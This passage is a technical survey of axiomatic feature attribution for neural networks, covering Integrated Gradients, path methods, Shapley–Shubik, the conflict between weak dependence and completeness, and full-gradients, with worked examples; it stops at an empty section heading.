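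A weaker claim is that every method satisfying the axioms is an average of path methods, with detours allowed. Lundstrom and colleagues leave this open, but they show that the claim needs at least a limit on the length of the paths. For $x_1x_2$, a path that circles the unit square clockwise $n$ times before taking the diagonal gives the attributions $(1/2 + n, 1/2 - n)$. Give weight 1/2 to the path with two loops, 1/4 to the path with four, 1/8 to the path with eight, and so on. Each path then adds more than 1 to the average for $x_1$, so that average is infinite.

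Adding affine scale invariance does not help, although a 2020 paper by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan claimed that it did. Lundstrom and colleagues take a path that goes once counterclockwise around the square and then along the diagonal. Stretching this path to fit any other baseline and input makes the method satisfy affine scale invariance. For $x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the loop contributes $(-1, 1)$ and the diagonal $(1/3, 2/3)$, so the attribution is $(-2/3, 5/3)$. The function again never decreases, so no average of monotone paths could produce the negative attribution to $x_1$.

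Some sources still repeat the original claim, although it has been refuted. A forum post, *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, cites Friedman for it when attributing outputs to activations inside a network, where detours can occur in practice.

### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues restore the theorem by adding one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity. A function $f$ is non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$ if its output never falls along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$. The axiom requires that no attribution be negative for such a function. The detour violates it, because it gives $x_2$ an attribution of $-1$ for a function that is non-decreasing from the baseline to the input.

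For continuously differentiable functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The proof first shifts and flips the features so that the baseline becomes zero and every displacement is positive. It then adds a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. For example, on the unit square, $f = x_1(1 - x_2)$ falls as $x_2$ rises. Adding $x_2$ gives $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, whose slopes, $1 - x_2$ and $1 - x_1$, are never negative there. Friedman's theorem therefore applies to the sum. Completeness and dummy determine the attribution for the added $x_2$, and by linearity, subtracting it gives the attribution for $f$.

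Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks, provided that the attribution exists and almost all of the averaged paths have no segment along which the network is not differentiable.

The new axiom is easy to accept for input features. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value can never lower the output, there is no decrease for a negative attribution to describe. The axiom is harder to accept for units inside a network, because conductance can violate it by following the path the activations actually take, including detours.

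### One path or an average of many

Shapley–Shubik satisfies every axiom mentioned so far, including symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with IG on $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, 3)$.

IG follows the points $(t, 3t)$. The first feature is smaller all along the line, so the output is $t$ and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Multiplying the gradient's components by the displacements 1 and 3, respectively, gives the attributions $(1, 0)$.

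Shapley–Shubik averages over the two orders in which the inputs can rise. If $x_1$ rises first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, then rises to 1 when $x_2$ goes from 0 to 3, which gives $(0, 1)$. If $x_2$ rises first, the output stays at 0 until $x_1$ rises, which gives $(1, 0)$. The average is $(1/2, 1/2)$.

Both answers are reasonable. IG credits the feature that limits the output along the whole path, while Shapley–Shubik divides the credit because neither feature raises the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". Shapley–Shubik is less sensitive to small input changes in this example. Moving the input from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1.01, 1)$ changes IG's attributions from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, while Shapley–Shubik gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ at both.

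The case for a single path is therefore mainly practical. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, and even one order takes about $n$ evaluations of the network, or 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. IG usually needs a few hundred gradients at most. Sarpong and Commey note that a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate, but for images each sampled order still takes many evaluations. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that Shapley–Shubik evaluates the network on patchworks of input and baseline that look like nothing in its training data. The half-dimmed photographs on IG's path are not training images either, though they may be less strange than the patchworks.

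### From symmetry to the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that if we use a single monotone path, only the straight line preserves symmetry. Their proof uses the baseline $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the input $(1, \dots, 1)$. If the path leaves the diagonal, one feature, say $x_1$, exceeds another, say $x_2$, on some stretch. They build a symmetric function that equals $x_1x_2$ on that stretch and is constant before and after it. The slope in $x_1$ is then $x_2$, the smaller of the two, and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$, the larger. Since both features rise by the same amount on the stretch, $x_1$ receives less attribution than $x_2$, which violates symmetry preservation.

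Lerma and Lucas object that the axiom applies only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A path may follow the straight line in those cases and go anywhere else in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an explicit example for two features with values between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\, t^{(x_i - x_i')^2} .$$

If the displacements are equal, the exponents are equal too, and the path is the straight line. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1, 1/2)$, however, the exponents are 1 and 1/4, so between the endpoints $x_2$ has always covered a larger fraction of its displacement than $x_1$. For $x_1x_2$, the attributions are $(2/5, 1/10)$ along this path and $(1/4, 1/4)$ under IG.

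Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line for it. The serial cost method, however, is a counterexample that economists designed for a purpose. Its path raises equal demands together, so it preserves symmetry, but it differs from the straight line whenever demands are unequal.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Their argument is that if every feature differs between baseline and input, affine scale invariance allows a change of units that turns the baseline into $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the input into $(1, \dots, 1)$. The symmetry argument then forces the path to be a straight line, which stays straight when the units change back.

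The serial cost method fails the test because equal speed depends on the units. In the example with cost $x_1^2x_2$ and demands $(1, 3)$, measuring agent 2's demand in units three times as large changes the demands to $(1, 1)$ and the cost function to $3x_1^2x_2$. The serial path now follows the diagonal all the way to the demands, and the cost shares change from $(2/3, 7/3)$ to $(2, 1)$.

How much this counts against the serial path depends on the data. A medical record mixes ages, temperatures and blood values, and the explanation should not depend on their units. The pixels of an image, however, share one scale, and rescaling them all together leaves the serial path unchanged. It is hard to see why anyone would rescale a single pixel, so the axiom that rules out the serial path is less compelling for images.

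Other researchers reject the straight line because of the attributions it produces. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) argues that straight paths can lead to flawed attributions, and integrates along geodesics, the shortest paths under a different measure of distance. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise. The paper shows that two symmetric features still receive equal attributions if they have equal values at every point of the path. However, a path that changes with the model generally violates linearity, because the attributions for $f$, $g$ and $f + g$ may then come from three different paths.

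### Characterizations that do not assume a path

In the 2025 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four characterizations of IG. The one based on symmetry singles out IG among monotone path methods. The other three single it out among all rules that turn an input, a baseline and a function into a list of attributions.

| Starting point | Axioms that leave only IG |
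|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| Any attribution rule | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| Any attribution rule | Completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetric monotonicity; for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity |
| Any attribution rule, analytic functions only | A fixed division of monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations |

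Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each attribution must then be proportional to the feature's value, just as the two departments paid in proportion to their hours. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, IG divides the total of 64 into $(16, 48)$. Shapley–Shubik gives $(19, 45)$, which violates the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for investors pooling money than for the features of a network.

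Symmetric monotonicity compares attributions per unit of change from baseline to input. If the slope of $f$ in feature $i$ is at most the slope of $g$ in feature $j$ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, then the attribution per unit change in feature $i$ under $f$ must be at most that for feature $j$ under $g$. A feature that does not change must receive zero attribution.

A small example shows how much this axiom determines. Let $f = x_1^2x_2$ and $g = x_1^3/3$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The slope of $f$ in $x_2$ and the slope of $g$ in $x_1$ are both $x_1^2$, so the attribution to $x_2$ under $f$ must equal the attribution to $x_1$ under $g$. Since $g$ depends only on $x_1$, dummy and completeness give $x_1$ the whole change of 1/3. Under $f$, $x_2$ therefore receives 1/3, and completeness leaves 2/3 for $x_1$. These attributions match IG and rule out Shapley–Shubik,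 which gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use similar steps to cover all polynomials, then approximate other functions by polynomials.

The last characterization starts with how to divide such products. Its first axiom concerns monomials, which are products of powers of the displacements, and says that each feature must receive a share in proportion to its exponent. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ receives 100/101 of the total and $x_2$ receives 1/101, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives each of them half. The second axiom extends this rule to analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. The attributions for the Taylor polynomials of $f$ around the baseline must approach those for $f$ as the order of the polynomials increases.

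Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the Taylor polynomials converge to $f$ all the way to the input, which is not always true. For $f(x) = 1/(1 + x^2)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes by $-0.8$. The polynomials $1 - x^2$ and $1 - x^2 + x^4$ change by $-4$ and $12$, and later ones change by even larger amounts. By completeness, the IG attributions for the polynomials equal these changes, so IG itself fails the axiom here, and the characterization is sound only where the series converges.

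Sarpong and Commey regard the agreement between several sets of axioms as support for IG, but they add that each characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. They are wrong about the path, because each characterization derives the straight line. The one based on symmetry assumes that a method follows some monotone path without specifying which, and the other three assume no path at all. All four do compare methods only in cases where IG exists. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and they recommend reading the more distinctive axioms as descriptions of the settings where IG is suitable.

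### The baseline stays open

In cost sharing, the problem fixes the baseline at zero demand, because there is nothing to pay for if no one demands anything. A network has no input that fixes the baseline in this way. For example, it scores a black image just as it does any other image.

The axioms do not fill this gap, because they all take the baseline as given and none compares the attributions of one input under two different reference points. Most of them hold $x$ and $x'$ fixed and compare features or functions. Affine scale invariance changes the baseline, but only by expressing the same reference point in new units. Proportionality is stated for a zero baseline, but the characterization that uses it extends the result to every other baseline through affine scale invariance.

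The minimum shows how much freedom this leaves. Keep the input at $(1, 3)$ and use IG throughout:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(2, 0)$ | 0 | $(-1/2, 3/2)$ |

In the last row, the path crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$ halfway. On the first half, $x_2$ is the smaller feature, so it receives half of its displacement of 3, which is 3/2. On the second half, $x_1$ is the smaller, so it receives half of its displacement of $-1$, which is $-1/2$. All three attributions come from the method that the axioms single out, so the axioms give no basis for choosing between them. The advice to choose a baseline with a score near zero doesn't either, since the output is exactly zero at each baseline.

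Affine scale invariance exposes a weakness in the common habit of always setting the baseline to zero. For a temperature input, the baseline is 0°F in a Fahrenheit version of the model but 0°C, or 32°F, in a Celsius version. In the earlier example, where the output rises by 0.5 per degree Fahrenheit, an input of 212°F receives 106 in the Fahrenheit version and 90 in the Celsius version. IG still satisfies the axiom, because the user has changed the baseline temperature as well as the units. An average over the data avoids the problem because it converts with the units, but so does any other temperature that the user picks once and converts correctly.

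Sundararajan and colleagues are right that attribution with a zero baseline corresponds to cost sharing, and the same is true of every other baseline. For any baseline $x'$, we can define the demands as $z = x - x'$ and the cost as $g(z) = f(x' + z) - f(x')$. Zero demand then costs nothing, and Aumann–Shapley pricing of $g$ gives IG for $f$ with baseline $x'$.

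## Weak dependence and its conflict with completeness

Weak dependence, unlike the cost-sharing axioms, compares the attributions one function receives at different inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret claim that, outside a few special cases, no attribution method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Their proof omits an assumption, and no ReLU network can compute the function in their example, but neither problem invalidates their claim.

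### One attribution per region

People usually explain a linear model by showing its weights, which are the same for every input. Srinivas and Fleuret want each linear region of a piecewise-linear function to have one fixed explanation too. Suppose that $f(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for every $x$ in $U_k$, where $U_1, U_2, \dots$ are open connected sets. An attribution satisfies weak dependence if, within each $U_k$, it depends only on $w_k$ and $b_k$, so it is the same for every $x$ there.

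Weak dependence reflects a local idea of importance, on which a feature matters if changing it would change the output a lot. Raising feature $i$ by a small amount has the same effect everywhere in a region, because the slope is entry $i$ of $w_k$. On this view, there is no reason to rank the features differently for two inputs in the same region.

The gradient at the input satisfies weak dependence because it equals $w_k$. Srinivas and Fleuret say the same of guided back-propagation, but this depends on which regions they mean. Consider the network

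$$g(x) = 1 + \max(0, x - 1) - \max(0, 1 - x),$$

which computes $x$ for every input. It has a single linear region but two activation regions, which meet at $x = 1$. Guided back-propagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit is on and the signal is positive. At $x = 2$ the first unit is on and receives a signal of 1, so the attribution is 1. At $x = 0$ only the second unit is on. It receives a signal of $-1$, which the method discards, so the attribution is 0. Guided back-propagation is thus constant within an activation region but not always within a linear region. The definition allows either reading, since it does not require the sets $U_k$ to be as large as possible.

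IG violates weak dependence even for a linear function. With $f(x) = 2x$ and baseline 0, it gives 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$, because the second input is farther from the baseline. The average gradient is 2 at both inputs. A fairer test is therefore whether the average gradient stays constant within a region, and for most functions it does not.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, use "weak dependence" in an unrelated sense, to describe a saliency map that depends too little on the classifier it is supposed to explain.

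### Input invariance

Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed input invariance in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) as a requirement that attributions mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. Their tests compare two networks, whereas weak dependence compares two inputs to one network.

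The first network, $f_1$, receives the original data. The second, $f_2$, receives the same data with a constant vector $m$ added to every example. To cancel the shift, Kindermans and colleagues change the bias of each first-layer unit from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$, where $w$ now stands for that unit's weights. Then $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$, and the gradients are equal too. Input invariance requires the attributions to be equal as well.

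For example, let $f_1(x) = 2x$ and $m = -1$, so that $f_2(x) = 2x + 2$. The input 0.5 to the first network becomes $-0.5$ for the second. Both networks output 1 and have slope 2. But with a baseline of 0, IG gives $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ for the first network and $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$ for the second.

Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on MNIST digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and shifting the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Gradients and guided back-propagation produced identical maps for the two networks, but IG with a baseline of zeros did not, nor did the gradient multiplied by the input. IG with a black baseline passed because black is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the baseline shifted with the data. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard, since a uniformly black baseline cannot match that pattern. With a shift computed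 from a hand-drawn cat, they made the cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

IG would have passed all these tests if the experimenters had also added $m$ to the baseline, because the displacement and the gradients along the path would then have been the same for both networks. The failures are a version of the temperature problem, in which a user changes the units but leaves the baseline at zero. They do not show that IG treats inputs in one region inconsistently.

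Whether input invariance is stronger than weak dependence depends on how broadly one reads it. Srinivas and Fleuret read it as requiring equal attributions wherever the model has the same linear formula, whereas their definition of weak dependence allows different attributions in two separate regions that share a formula. In the tests that Kindermans and colleagues ran, neither property implies the other. IG with a black baseline passes the uniform shift test but violates weak dependence. A rule that attributes $w_i + b$ to feature $i$, with $w$ and $b$ taken from the region's formula, satisfies weak dependence because it is constant within each region, but it fails input invariance because it gives 2 for $f_1$ and 4 for $f_2$.

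### The original example

To show how IG violates weak dependence, Srinivas and Fleuret use the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 \le 1 \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1, x_2 > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(c, c)$ with $c > 1$. Along the straight path between them, the gradient is $(1, 3)$ for the first $1/c$ of the path and $(3, 1)$ for the rest. IG multiplies the average gradient by the displacement $c$, which gives $(3c - 2,\ c + 2)$.

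| Input | Average gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 1.5)$ | $(5/3, 7/3)$ | $(2.5, 3.5)$ |
| $(2, 2)$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(4, 4)$ |
| $(4, 4)$ | $(2.5, 1.5)$ | $(10, 6)$ |

The formula $3x_1 + x_2$ holds at all three inputs, so the output there is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Yet IG ranks $x_2$ first at the first input, ties the features at the second, and ranks $x_1$ first at the third. The displacement is the same for both features, so it cannot explain the changing order. Srinivas and Fleuret call the attributions at the first two inputs counter-intuitive.

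The function is a poor choice, however, because it is discontinuous. At $(1, 0.5)$ the output is 2.5, and an arbitrarily small increase in $x_1$ drops it to 0. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so none can compute this one.

The problem does not appear for inputs on the diagonal, because their path crosses from one region to the other at $(1,1)$, where both formulas give 4. The output does not jump there, so the attributions have the right sum. For the input $(2, 1.5)$, the path leaves the lower square at $(1, 0.75)$, where the output falls from 3.25 to 0, and enters the upper region at $(4/3, 1)$, where the output jumps from 0 to 5. IG gives $(3, 2.75)$, which sums to 5.75, while the output is 7.5. IG therefore does not satisfy completeness for this function, although the example is meant to show what is lost by requiring completeness.

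### A continuous example

A one-unit ReLU network shows the same effect without any jumps:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 - 1).$$

Where $x_1 - x_2 < 1$, the unit is off and the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$. Where $x_1 - x_2 > 1$, it is on and the output is $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$. The gradients are again $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$.

In this example the inputs cannot lie on the diagonal. If a function is continuous, the formulas on either side of a border must agree along it, so the difference between their gradients must be perpendicular to the border. Here the difference is $(2, -2)$, and the border $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ runs parallel to the diagonal, so a path along the diagonal never reaches it.

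With baseline $(0,0)$, the unit switches on once the fraction $1/(x_1 - x_2)$ of the path lies behind. For three inputs in the region where the unit is on, this gives:

| Input | Share of path with unit on | Average gradient | IG | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 3.75)$ | 1/5 | $(1.4, 2.6)$ | $(7, 9.75)$ | 16.75 |
| $(4, 2)$ | 1/2 | $(2, 2)$ | $(8, 4)$ | 12 |
| $(6, 2)$ | 3/4 | $(2.5, 1.5)$ | $(15, 3)$ | 18 |

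The gradient at each of these inputs is $(3, 1)$. The average gradient along the path never equals it, because every path starts in the other region, where the gradient is $(1, 3)$. For the input $(5, 3.75)$, most of the path lies in that other region, and the average slope in $x_2$ is nearly twice the average slope in $x_1$.

The attributions in each row sum to the output, and the output at the baseline is 0, so IG satisfies completeness this time. Someone who wants to know how the output grew from 0 to 16.75 may well accept $(7, 9.75)$. These attributions mislead only someone who wants to know how the network responds at the input, so whether this counts as a fault depends on whether one should demand weak dependence.

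### Completeness in recoverable form

The sum form of completeness conflicts with weak dependence in an uninteresting way. If attributions are constant throughout a region, so is their sum, but the output changes with the input unless $w = 0$. Even the gradient of $f(x) = 2x$ fails this form of completeness, because it is 2 at every input while the output varies. But anyone who knows this gradient and the input can multiply them to get the output, so no information is missing.

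Srinivas and Fleuret therefore require only that the output be recoverable. Write $A(x)$ for the attributions at $x$. They call a method complete if there is a function $\phi$ such that

$$\phi\big(A(x),\ x\big) = f(x)$$

for every $f$ and every $x$. With a baseline $x'$, the condition becomes

$$\phi\big(A(x),\ A(x'),\ x,\ x'\big) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The same $\phi$ must work for all functions $f$. Otherwise $\phi$ could ignore the attributions and simply compute the output.

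IG satisfies the second condition if $\phi$ sums the attributions. The average gradient fails the sum form but satisfies the recoverable form, because $\phi$ can multiply it by the displacement before summing. The gradient at the input satisfies the recoverable form if $f$ is linear, since the change in output is then $w \cdot (x - x')$.

Dropping the baseline is still a bad idea in this looser form. Sensitivity(b) requires all attributions to be zero both for a function that is always 5 and for one that is always 7. At any given input, $\phi$ would then have to return both 5 and 7 from the same information.

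### The impossibility proof

Srinivas and Fleuret base their proof on the fact that an attribution for $n$ features has only $n$ numbers, while the formula $w \cdot x + b$ has $n + 1$ (the $n$ entries of $w$ and the constant $b$).

If a method satisfies weak dependence, its attribution within a region $U$ is some function $s(w, b)$ of the region's formula. According to the proof, $s$ must give the same attribution $a$ for two different formulas, $(w, b)$ and $(w^*, b^*)$, because it maps $n + 1$ numbers to $n$.

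Suppose the method is also complete without a baseline. Then for every $x$ in $U$, $\phi(a, x)$ must equal both $w \cdot x + b$ and $w^* \cdot x + b^*$. But two linear formulas that agree on an open set are identical, which contradicts our choice of two different ones.

If the baseline is in another region, we can keep the formula around it fixed, so that $A(x')$ and $f(x')$ do not change. Completeness then requires $w \cdot x + b - f(x')$ to equal $w^* \cdot x + b^* - f(x')$ for every $x$ in $U$, and the same contradiction follows. Srinivas and Fleuret change the formulas around both the input and the baseline, but changing the one around the input is enough. The argument fails if both points lie in the same region, because $b$ then cancels from the difference, and they list this case among their exceptions.

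For the gradient, the lost number is $b$. Lower the threshold in the continuous example from 1 to 1/2, which gives

$$x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac12).$$

The gradient is still $(3, 1)$ at the input $(4,2)$ and $(1, 3)$ at the baseline, but the output at $(4,2)$ is now 13 instead of 12. No $\phi$ that uses only the gradients at these two points can distinguish the two networks, although their outputs change by different amounts from the baseline to the input.

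Other methods may lose different information. For example, the rule that attributes $w_i + b$ to feature $i$ keeps some information about $b$, but with one feature it gives $2x + 1$ and $x + 2$ the same attribution, 3.

The constant can matter a lot in a deep network because it changes with the pattern of active units, which carries information about the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes an experiment in which a network that kept only this term classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with the 1% expected from guessing among the 100 classes.

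### What the count leaves out

The count alone does not prove the proposition, because $n + 1$ real numbers can be packed into $n$ without loss. With one feature and the formula $0.25x + 0.71$, interleaving the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 gives the attribution 0.2751. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover both numbers and compute the output at any input. With more digits, and conventions for signs and for numbers with two decimal expansions, such as $0.999\dots = 1$, this works for all formulas. The attribution is constant within a region and the output is recoverable, so this rule satisfies both weak dependence and completeness, contrary to the proposition as Srinivas and Fleuret state it.

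Such an attribution would be useless, because its size gives no information about the feature. If training changed $w$ from 0.1999 to 0.2, the attribution could also change far more than the weight did. The missing assumption is that $s$ is continuous, so that small changes in $w$ and $b$ cause only small changes in the attribution. The attribution may still jump when the input crosses from one region to another. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* adopts a related condition for its own method, requiring attributions to converge whenever a sequence of models converges uniformly.

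The proof works if the attribution is continuous. For one feature, the pairs $(w, b)$ are points in a plane. At each point on the unit circle, take the attribution there minus the attribution at the opposite point. Moving halfway around the circle swaps the two points, so this difference changes sign. Since it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, which means two different formulas have the same attribution. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to any number of features, because it says that a continuous map from a sphere in $n + 1$ dimensions to $n$ dimensions always sends some pair of opposite points to the same place.

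On a computer, the counting argument holds for a simpler reason. There are more lists of $n + 1$ 32-bit numbers than lists of $n$, so if attributions use the same precision as the formulas, some attributions must correspond to more than one formula.

For ReLU networks, the proof must also keep the function continuous. Changing the formula on one region and leaving the others alone could create a jump at the border. Adding regions between the baseline and the input avoids this. A ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces, so it can have one formula near the baseline, any other formula near the input, and pieces in between that join them.

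### A version without continuity

Sensitivity(b) can replace continuity if one rule $s(w, b)$ applies in every region. Compare two functions of one feature,

$$f_1(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x), \qquad f_2(x) = 2 - \max(0, 2 - x).$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ equal $x$ near the baseline 0. Both are flat around the input 3, where $f_1$ equals 1 and $f_2$ equals 2. Sensitivity(b) gives a function that is flat everywhere an attribution of zero. By weak dependence, any function that is flat around the input also gets zero there, because its formula there matches that of a constant function. So $f_1$ and $f_2$ both get zero at the input, and they also share their attribution at the baseline. But the output rises by 1 for $f_1$ and by 2 for $f_2$, and $\phi$ cannot return both. This argument does not rely on counting, and it also rules out the digit trick.

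*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves a similar result for a local form of Sensitivity(b), in which a feature gets zero if it has no effect near the input. Its example is a step function that is 0 for $x_1 < 0$ and 1 otherwise, with a baseline to the left of the step. If the input is far enough to the right of the step, the output is locally constant, as in other cases of saturation, so every feature gets zero even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline.

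### Full-gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that one number per feature is not enough, and they add attributions for the network's biases. They call the result full-gradients.

The idea is easiest to follow in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $k$ multiplies its output by $k$, because $\max(0, kz) = k\max(0, z)$. Thus $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

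$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

For a network with biases $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_F$, treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Scaling the real and the extra inputs together again scales the output, so

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j=1}^{F} \beta_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial \beta_j} .$$

Full-gradients consist of the $n$ input gradients $\partial f/\partial x_i$ and the $F$ bias terms $\beta_j\, \partial f/\partial \beta_j$.

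In the continuous example, the only bias is the $-1$ inside the ReLU. At $(4, 2)$ the input gradient is $(3, 1)$, so the input part of the sum is $3 \times 4 + 1 \times 2 = 14$. The unit is on and the network doubles its output, so the derivative with respect to the bias is 2 and the bias part is $2 \times (-1) = -2$. The sum is 12, the network's output. At $(6, 2)$ the input part is 20 and the bias part is still $-2$, which gives 18. The full-gradients, $(3, 1)$ and $-2$, are the same at both inputs and recover the output exactly.

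Weak dependence again holds only within activation regions. The earlier network $g(x) = 1 + \max(0, x-1) - \max(0, 1-x)$ has an output bias of 1 and biases of $-1$ and 1 in its two units. These three biases contribute $(1, -1, 0)$ at $x = 2$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ at $x = 0$, although $g(x) = x$ everywhere. A network that computes $x$ directly has no bias terms, so full-gradients give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, which violates implementation invariance.

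The total of the bias terms avoids this problem because it equals the constant $b$ of the region's formula, which is 0 at both inputs of $g$. Reporting $w$ and $b$, which takes $n + 1$ numbers, would therefore satisfy both properties. Full-gradients use more numbers to show which units the constant comes from.

It is less clear that this helps someone who wants to know which features mattered. Srinivas and Fleuret apply the method to the saturated network $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The constant outside the ReLU gets 1, the bias inside it gets 0, and the input's gradient is 0. They count the lack of a baseline as an advantage. But none of the three terms credits the feature with the output's rise from 0 to 1, because full-gradients break down the output at a single input, whereas IG divides up the change in output from one input to another.

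### Networks that are not piecewise linear

To cover smooth activation functions, Srinivas and Fleuret replace each one with its tangent at the current input and treat the tangent's constant term as an "implicit" bias. For example, a unit that computes $z^2$ has slope 6 at $z = 3$, so the input part is $6 \times 3 = 18$. The output is 9, so the implicit bias is $-9$. This preserves completeness by definition, since the implicit bias is the output minus the input part. But a curved function has no linear regions in which the slope and implicit bias could stay constant, so both change with every input.

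*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that the difficulty matters for transformers. If we count only the network's actual biases, ordinary convolutional networks with ReLUs satisfy the full-gradient formula, but several parts of a transformer do not. Attention multiplies signals, and multiplying two signals that each satisfy the formula makes the gradient terms add up to twice the output. Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation, and dividing one such signal by another makes the terms add up to zero.

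Mehri and colleagues make the attributions sum to the correct total by changing the backward pass. They treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants, and they halve the gradients where two branches are multiplied. On a vision transformer, this raised the average score of a FullGrad variant from 48.1 to 62.8 in a test that deletes the most influential parts of an image first. However, the modified gradients no longer measure how the output responds to a small change. For $z^2$ at $z = 3$, treating one factor as a constant gives a slope of 3, which multiplied by $z$ gives the correct total of 9, but the true slope is 6.

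### The FullGrad picture

A modern image network has too many biases for anyone to read its full-gradients as a list, so Srinivas and Fleuret combine the full-gradients of a convolutional network into one picture, called FullGrad. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the image, so the bias terms of each filter form a small map. Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values in each map, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarge the map to the size of the image. They do the same with the gradient times the input, then add all the maps together.

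The picture has one number per pixel, so the impossibility result applies again, as they acknowledge. Each step in making the picture also loses information. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so the contributions 12, 2 and $-2$ in the continuous example add up to 16 instead of 12. Rescaling removes the relative size of the maps. The biases of fully connected layers have no position in the image, so the picture leaves them out. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the picture vary within a region, which violates weak dependence too. Leaving out that multiplication could restore weak dependence, and other changes could restore completeness, but no change can restore both.

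Later summaries sometimes miss the difference between the full-gradients and the saliency map made from them. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as exactly complete, which is true only of the full-gradients. Their formula also adds the whole bias contribution to every feature. Applied literally to the example at $(4, 2)$, it gives $(12 - 2,\ 2 - 2) = (10, 0)$, which sums to 10, not 12.

In 2019, Srinivas and Fleuret compared FullGrad's saliency maps with those from IG, plain gradients and other methods of the time, and FullGrad came first in both main tests. In the first, they blackened the pixels that each method ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs and measured how much the output changed. FullGrad caused the smallest change. In the second, they removed the pixels ranked highest in CIFAR-100 images and retrained the network. FullGrad lowered its accuracy the most.

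Their tests on MNIST gave different results. One task was to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. FullGrad without absolute values shifted the network's log-odds by 12.93 on average, compared with 11.92 for plain gradients, 10.81 for IG and 8.26 for standard FullGrad, but the standard deviations were around 20. When they blackened low-ranked pixels on MNIST, IG did best. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the data favoured IG, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and the test replaces pixels with black. With a black baseline, IG gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, so the test would begin by replacing pixels that are already black, which leaves the image unchanged.

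## When baseline and input share a linear region

Srinivas and Fleuret allow two exceptions to their impossibility result. An attribution method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness if the baseline and the input lie on the same linear piece, or if the network has no biases. In their supplement they dismiss both as "corner cases". Yang, Akhtar and colleagues built a new sampling method on the first exception in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). They argue that a path method satisfies weak dependence if its baseline comes from the input's neighbourhood. Their claim holds for the average gradient but not for the attributions.

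### How the constant cancels

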